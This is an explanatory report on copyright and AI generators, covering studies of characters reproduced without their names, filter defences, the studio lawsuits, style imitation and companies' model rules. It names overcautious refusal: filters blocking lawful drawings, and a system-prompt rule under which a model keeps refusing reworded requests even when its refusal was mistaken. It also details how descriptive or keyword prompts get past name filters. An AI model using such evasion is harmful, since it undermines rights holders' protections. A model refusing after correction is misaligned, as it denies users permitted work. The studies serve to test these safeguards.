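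*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image generators, including OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and one video generator on 50 popular characters, from Batman to Pikachu. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, judged whether each character was recognizable. On a sample of 200 pictures, its judgments matched those of the majority of six researchers 82.5% of the time.

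In the main results, Playground v2.5, an open model, drew about 60% of the characters from their names alone and about 48% from 60-word descriptions that left the names out. A filter that checks only for names would therefore still allow most of the characters the model can draw. DALL·E 3 blocked names but still drew some characters from descriptions.

Much shorter prompts worked too. The researchers ranked words by how often they appeared with a character's name in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. A prompt of five of these words was nearly as effective as a 60-word description, and a prompt of 20 was more effective. The two words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Misspelling a character's name usually kept the character out of the picture.

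Later models behave in much the same way. Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). On average, about 50% of the prompts that named the subject produced a recognizable result, compared with 27–28% of those that gave only a description or keywords. When the prompt gave no name, the result was recognizable in nearly half of the tests for superheroes and fewer than one in ten for celebrities.

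These figures are rough. The model that judged the pictures was right only 68% of the time on a separate set of test images, and it tended to report famous characters and brands that weren't there. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters. They also left out some newer generators available at the time, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro.

The prompts without names also made their subjects easy to identify. One described Apple's logo as a fruit with a bite taken out of it, belonging to a technology company in California. The study shows how well a user can get around a name filter, but not how often someone who asks only for "a superhero" gets Superman. Neither study measured that rate, which would be more useful for judging accidental copying.

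Removing official artwork from the training data may not stop a model from drawing protected characters. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, note that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without being explicitly trained on it. One possible reason is that people photograph costumes, toys and murals, so a character can enter the training data without any official picture. A photographer can license a photograph of a Disney character to everyone, but can't license Disney's rights in the character.

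### Rewriting prompts and steering away from a character

He and colleagues also tested two defences that don't require retraining the generator. In prompt rewriting, which OpenAI already used for DALL·E 3, a language model turns the user's request into a more generic description before the generator sees it. The other defence, a negative prompt, lists what the picture should not contain. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once for the wanted prompt (ε₊) and once for the negative prompt (ε₋), then combines the two:

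ε = ε₋ + w(ε₊ − ε₋)

The number w sets how strongly the generator follows the wanted prompt and avoids the negative one. Most of these tests set w to 3, which makes the formula 3ε₊ − 2ε₋. Subtracting 2ε₋ pushes the picture away from what the negative prompt describes.

The table shows how many of the 50 characters remained recognizable in pictures by Playground v2.5, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Rewritten prompt |
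|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Rewriting the prompt alone still produced almost half of the recognizable characters. The rewritten prompt for Mario shows why. It left out his name but kept the red shirt, blue overalls, bushy moustache and red cap. Failed rewrites contained more of the words associated with the character in captions than successful ones did. The negative prompt "copyrighted character" had no effect, probably because hardly any captions contain the phrase.

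Combining rewriting with a detailed negative prompt also worked on the other open image models, and cut the number of characters Stable Diffusion XL reproduced from 33 to fewer than 2. It was less effective on the video generator, where the number fell from about 28 to 11. The pictures still matched the general request, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey, but that is a fairly low bar because a user who asked for Mickey may not want a different mouse.

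The larger limitation is that the system has to know which character to avoid. He et al. mostly assumed that something else would identify the character, which is hard when the prompt never names one. A developer can instead check the finished picture. *AMCR* (2025) proposes checking both the prompt and the picture, because indirect prompts get past filters that check only the user's words.

Any such check needs a list of characters or a way to recognize them, and it can block too much. *InGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter for image generators, tests whether the filter can block five listed characters while allowing unlisted ones and lookalikes. One of the five is Snow White. Disney's 1937 design is still under copyright, but the Brothers Grimm published the fairy tale in 1812, so anyone may draw their own version of the black-haired girl and the seven dwarfs. A filter that matches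 only her name would block those drawings too.

Companies' defences vary widely. In the tests by Hoag and colleagues, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1% of prompts, while Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about half. The three strictest models refused around 80% of prompts that gave a name, but only 1–2% of all prompts about logos. Drawing a logo is often lawful, so that low rate isn't necessarily a mistake. The three open models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused no prompts.

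### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court has since combined the two suits. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists Superman, Bugs Bunny, Bart Simpson, Yoda and Darth Vader among the characters at issue. The studios object to both the training and the pictures users can make. The Warner Bros. complaint alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" was enough to produce Superman and Batman, the same behaviour that He and colleagues measured.

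Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also argues that the studios have "unclean hands" because they train or use similar AI tools themselves, which would show that the industry considers such training fair. This argument has some bearing on training but much less on output, because a studio that trains a model for its own storyboards hasn't agreed to let others sell pictures of Darth Vader.

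In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covers only AI used for pictures and videos aimed at consumers, and on June 29 Midjourney asked the court to lift that limit. *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition and said the studios want Midjourney to stop copying, not to shut down.

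Under a September 29 order, Midjourney must also copy all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. Someone at the company must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on fair use.

### Who is liable for the picture

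A direct infringer is the person or company that makes the copy. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement, and US copyright law has two main forms of it. Contributory liability applies to those who help or encourage the infringer. Vicarious liability applies to those who profit from infringement they had the power to stop.

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026. Sony Music and other record companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were sharing pirated songs, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", not merely because it knew about the infringement (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’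 Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*).

A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement (inducement) or sold a service tailored to infringement. Mondaq explains a tailored service as one with no substantial lawful uses. Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor sold such a service. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

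In July 2026 Midjourney cited *Cox* in a motion to defeat the studios' contributory infringement claim. The decision clearly helps Midjourney in one respect, because people use it for landscapes, product sketches and many other lawful pictures, so the studios would struggle to show that it is tailored to infringement. After *Cox*, knowing that some subscribers generate pictures of Darth Vader also isn't enough to make the company liable for those pictures.

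The studios replied in August that Midjourney misreads the decision, which still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They are right that such claims survive, but they still have to prove that Midjourney intentionally promoted infringement. Their complaints cite pictures of famous characters in Midjourney's public gallery, which is better evidence than its failure to block the characters, because the Supreme Court said in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) that failing to filter isn't enough on its own. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

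*Cox* does not settle the direct infringement claim, which requires neither knowledge nor intent. Cox carried files its customers chose, whereas Midjourney's own model produces the picture on the company's computers. Midjourney's safest position would be to argue both that users make the copies and that, after *Cox*, the company isn't responsible for what they do. If a judge accepted both arguments, the studios might be able to sue only individual subscribers.

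That position has a serious problem when a model draws a character the user didn't name. A user who types "Darth Vader" has arguably chosen to copy him, but if a user types "classic comic book superhero battle" and gets Superman, it's hard to say that the user, rather than the company that trained the model, caused the copying. In February 2024 a Chinese court held an image service liable for generating Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, as He and colleagues note.

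An assistant's maker shouldn't rely much on *Cox*. It protects a company whose customers misuse a general service, but it doesn't address who makes the copy when the service itself draws the image.

### Sora 2 and the Disney licence

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, along with a social app for sharing the videos (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). The Wall Street Journal had reported the day before that characters could appear in the videos unless their owners opted out. Within days, clips of Pikachu and SpongeBob had spread widely.

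An opt-out rule reverses the normal order in copyright, where the person who wants to use a work asks first. It also works worst for copyright owners with little time or money. Disney can employ someone to send lists of characters to every AI company, but the author of a small web comic may never learn that opting out is possible. On October 3 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule that Sora already had for real people's faces.

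In December 2025, Disney signed a three-year licensing deal that would let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters, and it planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence did not cover actors' faces or voices. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the partnership ended before the investment went through, according to DoNews' *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026).

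Sora has been unavailable since April 26. By October OpenAI was in talks to hand it to a film-technology start-up whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a summary of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. In August Disney announced a deal with TikTok that lets creators use material from hundreds of Disney films and shows, starting with a trial in the United States.

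A licence changes what an assistant should do, but only within the licence's terms. The assistant needs to know which characters the licence covers, in which product, for what uses and until when. A licence for Elsa doesn't cover Pikachu, and permission to make a picture for the family doesn't let the user sell it. Because OpenAI's licence lasted only a few months, keeping such permissions in a list that the company can update makes more sense than training them into the model.

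Licences also affect the argument over whether unlicensed pictures are fair use. The Disney deal suggests that companies will pay for the right to generate characters, which is evidence of a market under the fourth fair use factor. The evidence isn't very strong, since the deal collapsed before OpenAI had offered the characters for long, but the deal still makes it harder to argue that no such market could exist.

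### One birthday banner under three policies

A father asks an assistant for a banner that says "Happy 5th Birthday, Maya", with Buzz Lightyear from *Toy Story* flying across it. He wants to print it once and hang it in the living room. If the assistant's policy were to draw whatever a private user requests, it would make the banner.

That argument has considerable merit. Parents have long drawn film characters on cakes and cards, and one more drawing probably does Disney no harm. But the case for making a banner is weaker than the case for writing a bedtime story. The assistant would copy Buzz's design rather than just his name and personality, the banner contains no commentary on *Toy Story*, and it would directly replace licensed party banners sold in shops. If a popular assistant made such banners free for everyone, those sales could fall noticeably. The company that runs the assistant,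 and perhaps charges for it, may also be the one that legally makes the copy.

The assistant can instead offer an original figure. Anthropic's ban on drawing known characters pushes Claude towards this policy. The assistant might draw a new astronaut, perhaps a girl who looks like Maya, with rockets, planets and her name in big letters. It should tell the father that the astronaut isn't Buzz, since he would otherwise find out at the printer's. It can also leave a space for an official sticker.

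The new figure has to differ from the original in more than name. As the tests of prompt rewriting showed, a description that leaves out only the name still tends to produce the character. "A space ranger with a purple hood, white and green armour and a big chin" still describes Buzz, so the assistant should choose a different suit, face and colours, then check the finished picture before sending it. This policy will disappoint Maya if she wanted only Buzz.

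Under a licence-only policy, the assistant draws Buzz if its maker has permission from Disney that covers home printing, and otherwise offers the new astronaut. When there is a licence, Maya gets the character she wanted and Disney gets paid. But the answer depends on business deals that users can't see. The same father might get Buzz in January and a refusal in May, or find that one assistant can draw Buzz and another can't. Large studios will also find it much easier to negotiate licences than independent artists will, although the assistant still won't draw the characters of an artist who never signs one.

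The licence-only policy is the best of the three for ordinary pictures of protected characters, as long as the assistant offers a good original figure when it has no licence. It shouldn't apply to every picture of a famous character. A cartoon that uses Buzz to mock Disney's ticket prices has a fair use argument that the banner lacks. And if Maya has drawn Buzz herself, the assistant can put a scan of her drawing on the banner, because it then adds only the lettering and the stars.

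## Imitating an author's or artist's style

A user who asks for a story "like Sally Rooney" wants her flat, closely observed sentences and her dialogue without quotation marks, and usually has no particular scene or character of hers in mind. This is legally easier than a request for song lyrics or a picture of Buzz Lightyear, because copyright doesn't cover style. The difficulty is mostly economic, since a distinctive style may be most of what a living writer or illustrator has to sell, and an assistant can imitate it for thousands of people at once.

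### Why nobody owns a style

Copyright does not protect style, a rule lawyers rarely dispute. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is". The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) collects earlier decisions that agree, including one in which a court in California called style an idea "no matter how creative".

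The rule that no one can own a style also has practical reasons. Cormac McCarthy wrote dialogue without quotation marks too, so Rooney could not claim that habit as hers alone. If she claimed a combination of habits instead, a judge would have to decide how many were enough to make the style hers. The law professor Pamela Samuelson told the Copyright Office that a style people can identify only by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect.

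Style and expression overlap, though. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time", and at least one older case supports him. In 1976 Saul Steinberg drew a *New Yorker* cover that showed a few Manhattan blocks in great detail and the rest of the world as a thin strip. Columbia Pictures later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster showing the view east across the Atlantic to Moscow. Anyone could use Steinberg's joke about how New Yorkers see the world, but the poster's artist had worked from his picture and copied the look of particular buildings, the lettering and the high angle. In 1987 a federal judge in New York held that the poster infringed. He counted the shared style as part of the evidence, because style is one ingredient of expression.

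An imitation gets riskier the more it draws on a single picture rather than the artist's whole body of work. With prose, the risk is that the new story borrows a memorable phrase or follows a particular scene.

### Using the artist's name

An imitation that copyright allows can still break other laws. State right-of-publicity laws let people control commercial uses of their identity. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, forbids false endorsement, or wrongly suggesting that someone made or approved a product.

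The best-known cases concern singers. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. Although the agency had permission to use the song, the Ninth Circuit let Midler sue in 1988 because the imitation took her identity. Tom Waits won a similar case over a snack commercial in 1992.

A voice identifies one person much more reliably than a prose style does, and judges disagree about whether a style counts as part of a person's identity. The Copyright Office notes that a federal court in Texas has treated a musician's "performing style" as part of his identity, but one in New York refused to read that state's statute so broadly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, told the Office that mimicking a writer's style might be unfair competition, especially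 if it deceives buyers or exploits the writer's reputation.

Most of these claims depend on what the public sees. Buyers see Rooney's name if a user puts it on a cover, but not if the user only types it into a private chat. Sometimes an artist's name stays attached to an imitation even though nobody means to deceive anyone. An anonymous artist told the Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's work.

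Adobe proposed a new federal right against people who intentionally use AI to imitate an artist's personal style for commercial gain. The Copyright Office took the harm seriously but didn't recommend a federal right in style. It thought existing laws might be enough and was open to reconsidering if they weren't.

### OpenAI's rule and the Studio Ghibli pictures

OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for images than copyright law requires. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, DALL·E 3's 2023 documentation described refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI repeated the rule on March 25, 2025, when it released a new image generator in ChatGPT.

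Within days, users had turned family photographs and internet memes into scenes that looked like the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI largely encouraged them. Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture, and the company said it still blocked individual living artists' styles but permitted "broader studio styles" (Fortune, 2025). The generator applied this policy inconsistently. In tests described in The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli pictures worked and others produced copyright warnings.

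There is a case for treating studios differently, because many people create a studio's look over decades, which makes it a bit like a genre. That argument doesn't fit Ghibli very well, because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed its most famous films, is alive. Under the rule, a user who typed his name should have been refused, while one who typed the studio's name could get much the same picture. The rule protects names more than styles, so it doesn't help animators whose names the public doesn't know.

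McKernan's experience supports the living-artist rule better than copyright does. People often post generated pictures with the prompt, so the artist's name becomes attached to work the artist never made. A generated picture can also replace a commission as soon as it's finished.

A picture in a permitted style can still be unlawful because of what else it copies. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* mentions one of the most popular Ghibli imitations, a *Lord of the Rings* trailer. Ghibli doesn't own the trailer's look, but the trailer used scenes and characters from a film that someone else owns.

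These statements date from spring 2025 and describe one company's products, not an industry rule. Text assistants have been more permissive, at least in practice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) mentions that AI developers have blocked prompts for writing "in the style of" specific authors. Yet the three assistants tested in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all imitated living novelists named in the prompts.

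### How good the imitations are

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether AI could imitate a literary author as well as a trained writer can. They paid 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (graduate degrees in creative writing) $75 per passage, with no time limit. The 50 authors imitated ranged from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney. Writers and AI assistants received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of a passage the author had written. Each then wrote a version of that passage in up to 450 words.

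In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages that the test outlines were based on from the training data.

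The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They made 10,920 comparisons, each between a human passage and an AI passage, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original.

The team reports the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that a reader chose the human one. Every vote for one passage is a vote against the other, so if p is the share of votes for the AI, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

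OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the AI won about 74% of the votes, or nearly three to one rather than eight to one. The table gives the AI's share of the votes, with the odds ratio in brackets. The shares for fine-tuning are the team's own estimates, and the shares for prompting follow from the formula.

| Method | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
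|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | MFA-trained | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) |
| Prompting | General | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuning | MFA-trained | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| Fine-tuning | General | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

With ordinary prompting, the trained writers clearly preferred human work, while general readers had no clear preference on style and slightly preferred the quality of the AI's writing. Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. The fine-tuned models won more than half the votes on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. How much an author had published made almost no difference.

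Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect as AI writing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it flagged none of the human passages. Fine-tuning seems to have had this effect partly because it removed clichés, which the expert readers had penalized.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, while the MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. These figures exclude the considerable work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel.

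The study shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author better than a trained writer can over about a page, but not that anyone prefers the model to Rooney. The human competitors were imitating someone else's voice and following someone else's outline, which isn't how they would write their own best work. The fine-tuning results depend on only 30 AI passages, one per author, so a high score for one author may reflect a single good passage. General readers leaned towards the AI overall, but they agreed with one another only a little more often than chance would predict.

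The other finding, that experts rejected prompted imitations, probably holds less well now. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and experts may no longer reject imitations from the models of late 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The quiz offers some support, but the majority is modest and a newspaper quiz doesn't repeat the experiment.

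### Many lawful imitations and one market

The passages produced after fine-tuning shared little wording with the authors' own writing, so most of them were probably lawful as imitations. Market dilution is the argument that such works can still count against the model's developer. If a model floods a market with competing books, sales of the books it trained on may fall, and a court could weigh that loss under the fourth fair use factor. This argument wouldn't make a story in Rooney's style an infringement, because it concerns whether the developer could lawfully copy books for training.

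Chhabria developed the dilution theory largely on his own initiative in *Kadrey*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. The authors hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint, and at the hearing he repeatedly asked whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025). He rejected the two kinds of harm the authors did rely on. Llama wouldn't reproduce more than 50 words of any of their books, and he thought counting lost licence fees for training would be circular, because every fair use deprives an owner of a fee for that use.

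*Campbell* held that substitution is the only market harm that counts. Chhabria answered that "indirect substitution is still substitution", because an AI-generated romance novel replaces a human-written one when a reader buys it instead. He reasoned that a single similar book does too little damage to matter, but a language model can produce millions. He expected that Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive, but that AI books could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

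The authors lost because they hadn't shown that Llama could write competing books, which of their books would face that competition, or how many sales they would lose. They also needed to compare the actual market with one in which developers trained models without copyrighted books, since those models might produce many novels too. Meta's expert had found no effect on the authors' sales shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria still predicted that plaintiffs would often win similar cases by arguing dilution.

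The US Copyright Office had reached a similar view in May 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It called the question "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. It applied the argument directly to style, suggesting that the Ghibli pictures could undermine the studio's licensing opportunities. Judges don't have to follow the report, which the Office released only as a "pre-publication" version. The Office had not issued a final version by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025).

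Chakrabarty and colleagues think that their results help answer Chhabria's questions and that he was too optimistic about famous authors. They argue that if readers like imitations of a distinctive voice, the authors with the most distinctive voices have the most to lose. But Chhabria thought famous authors were safe because people look for their names, and the readers in the study didn't know who had written what. The team acknowledges that readers might choose differently if they knew a text came from AI, though a low enough price could still persuade them.

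Opponents of the theory say it turns ordinary competition into a legal injury. Writers have always been free to enter a genre, study its best-selling author and take some of that author's readers. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes two briefs making this argument. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours wide access to creative work, argues that the fourth factor covers substitutes for protected expression, "not new works that compete for the same readers". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of Julia Quinn, author of the *Bridgerton* novels, who has no right to keep other romances off the market even if readers buy them instead of hers.

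Meta had relied on *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the game company Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the new games would compete with Sega's. Chhabria distinguished the case because Accolade needed only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model gets better at writing by training on the authors' expression.

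That difference is real, but it concerns what the developer copied, and the reader who buys the new romance still gets nothing that Quinn owns. The objection has more precedent behind it, but the best argument for dilution is that fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, so a judge deciding whether to excuse it may reasonably consider everything the copying led to.

No appeals court has settled the question. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross Intelligence is the first federal appellate decision on AI training. But that ruling concerned a direct rival to Westlaw that generated no new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases. Kang reports that at least 44 of the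 56 outside briefs in the authors' case against OpenAI discuss dilution. One, from creative-industry unions, quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre authors would worry about the company's models "substituting for them on Amazon". The quote supports the authors' account of what OpenAI foresaw, but it isn't evidence of lost sales.

### Whether assistants should refuse named authors

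Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers may train general models on copyrighted books but must stop them from imitating individual authors, except in parody. They admit that users can get around this rule by rephrasing. For example, a user could describe Sally Rooney's style without naming her, by asking for short declarative sentences, no quotation marks and two clever characters who fail to say what they mean.

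The compromise also matches the harm poorly. If Chhabria is right, dilution mainly hurts little-known writers, and hardly anyone types their names into a prompt. Blocking Rooney's name would not prevent a million generic romances, but it would hinder students who want to understand how her sentences work. An assistant should therefore imitate named novelists when asked to in ordinary private requests.

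A company that fine-tunes a model on one living author's complete works to sell imitations is in a much weaker position and should get a licence. Judge Chhabria noted that training a model to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general one. The company would also need the author's name to advertise its product.

### A story in the manner of Kazuo Ishiguro

If a user asks for a 1,000-word story in the style of Kazuo Ishiguro about a retired ferry captain, to read to a writing group, the assistant should write it. The story can have a courteous first-person narrator who goes back over a small incident from years ago, corrects his own memory of it, and avoids what matters until nearly the end. These techniques appear in several of Ishiguro's novels and in many other writers' books.

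When imitating an author's style, the assistant should avoid copying what is specific to one book. In *The Remains of the Day*, a butler who practises jokes to please his American employer drives across England to see a former housekeeper, whom he failed to love when he had the chance. If a story in Ishiguro's style has a captain who practises jokes for an American shipowner and drives across England to see his former purser, it has Ishiguro's plot with different jobs. As a rough test, a feature that occurs across an author's work and in other writers' work is probably style, while one that occurs in only one book may be expression. The test fails for recurring characters, who can appear in a dozen books and still be protected. The assistant should also check its draft for sentences it may have memorized.

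The same approach works for pictures. The assistant may use a living illustrator's flat colours and thick outlines, but may not copy the arrangement of one well-known print. If the assistant's maker blocks artists' names, the assistant can ask which features the user likes and work from those.

If the user wants to post the captain's story as a newly discovered work by Ishiguro, however, the assistant should refuse to help with the false attribution. It should also refuse to help with a fake endorsement or a cover that prints his name in large type. It can still offer the story for the user to publish as their own. The user can also mention Ishiguro in an accurate description, such as "An exercise in the manner of Kazuo Ishiguro" at the top of a handout.

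A user who wants to sell stories with an Ishiguro-like narrator under their own name is doing what novelists have always done, and the assistant can help. The request is harder if a user wants thirty short romances aimed at the readers of one little-known living author, with covers that match hers and a pen name one letter away from hers. The assistant should refuse the covers and the pen name, because they work only if her readers mistake the books for hers. Without them, the plan is lawful competition. Thirty books may well hurt her more than one would, but any limit meant to prevent that harm should depend on volume and apply to all mass-produced fiction, whether or not the user names an author.

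## The companies' written rules and where they conflict

AI companies write some copyright rules for their customers and others for their models. Customers accept usage policies and can lose access if they break them. Behaviour rules and system prompts are instructions to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all forbid customers from infringing copyright, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about how their models should respond when someone asks for lyrics or a drawing of Sonic the Hedgehog.

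### OpenAI's one sentence

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with copyright mainly in one sentence, which says the assistant must "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful (OpenAI, 2025). In one of its two examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that isn't in the public domain, and the assistant declines to give them in full but offers to analyse the themes. In the other, a user links to a paywalled news article, and the assistant says it can't bypass the paywall and asks what information they need.

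The sentence has Root authority, the highest of five levels, so users, developers and even OpenAI's own system messages can't override it. The rules on weapons and on sexual content involving minors are also at that level. OpenAI reserves Root mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority, so copyright is presumably there because infringement breaks the law.

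The rule is to respect creators' rights, not to withhold every protected text, so its high level of authority matters less than it seems. A lyric site licensed by the publishers wouldn't need to override the rule, because showing the lyrics violates nobody's rights. But the Spec doesn't work through that case, and a model can't check the licence.

Two other passages fill some of the gaps. The assistant must treat forbidden text the same way when it is disguised, for example in code or in another language. But it may translate, summarize or correct material the user pastes in, and should assume the user has the right to provide it, though it can't supply missing parts or retrieve the material from a title or a link. So the assistant can translate the whole Szymborska poem into English if the user pastes it in, but not from memory if the user only names it.

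The sentence and both examples go back to the first Model Spec, from May 2024. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi called the examples "importantly distinct". One difference that matters to users is that most lyric sites are free to read, while a paywalled article is for sale to the person asking for it. Withholding lyrics therefore mainly protects the sites' licences.

OpenAI's rule on creators has changed more in rank than in wording. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level from Platform to Root and placed it above system messages, which previously had the same authority, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The notes describe the August 18, 2026 update as mostly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. They list no change to the rule on creators but mention "a few other small changes", so the wording may have shifted slightly since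 October 2025.

The sentence doesn't cover fictional characters, drawings or style. OpenAI has announced its rules on those subjects, such as the one on living artists' styles, mainly alongside particular products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec partly as a target rather than a description of what the models already do.

### Anthropic's usage policy and constitution

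Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using Claude to infringe other people's intellectual property. The policy covers both the Claude app and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. It leaves customers to work out what counts as infringement.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and judgment the company wants Claude to have. It lists intellectual property among the many things Claude should weigh, along with creative expression and access to information. It says Claude should care about creators' rights and not help anyone infringe them, but should also recognize that analysis, brief quotation and parody are usually legitimate. This position is fairly close to US fair use.

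The constitution generally favors judgment over fixed rules, though it says rules are more predictable and harder for users to argue their way around. Eight months later, Anthropic gave one of its models a set of strict copyright rules, so it seems to have decided that copyright needed some fixed rules.

### The Fable 5.1 prompt, clause by clause

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026) contains two long paragraphs on protected works. Willison compared it with the published prompt for Fable 5, the previous version, and found that both paragraphs were new.

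The paragraph on text first bans reproducing "song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". The ban has no minimum length, so it applies even to a single line. The paragraph lists several kinds of requests for only part of a work, such as the last lines or the chorus. It also covers a melody written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in one at a time while describing the song as their own.

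After declining a request once, Claude must decline "narrower or reworded versions" of it for the rest of the conversation and offer to describe or analyse the work. This stops a user from collecting a song one line at a time. It also blocks people who reduce an excessive request, such as a reviewer who is refused a whole song and then asks for one line to quote.

Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Anthropic's examples are a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the libretto of a Puccini opera. Claude must rely on its own knowledge of a work's date, whatever the user says, and decline if it isn't sure. The exemption doesn't mention prose, so read literally, it lets Claude recite "To Autumn" but not the first page of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813). Anthropic probably didn't intend this, and Claude may well recite old prose anyway.

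A more serious problem is that a mistaken refusal is hard to correct. Suppose Claude misdates a 1912 song to 1932 and refuses the request. Giving the right date won't help, because Claude must discount the user's word, and asking again counts as rewording a declined request. Starting a new conversation might help, but a better rule would let Claude reverse the refusal when a web search or library record confirms the right date.

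The second paragraph extends the ban to pictures. Claude draws by writing code because Anthropic doesn't offer a separate image generator, and the prompt covers all such drawings, including web-page mockups and ASCII art. Claude may not reproduce a specific artwork, cover, poster, logo, set of app icons or product design. The ban is broader for known characters, which Claude may not draw "at all", whatever the pose, colours or scene.

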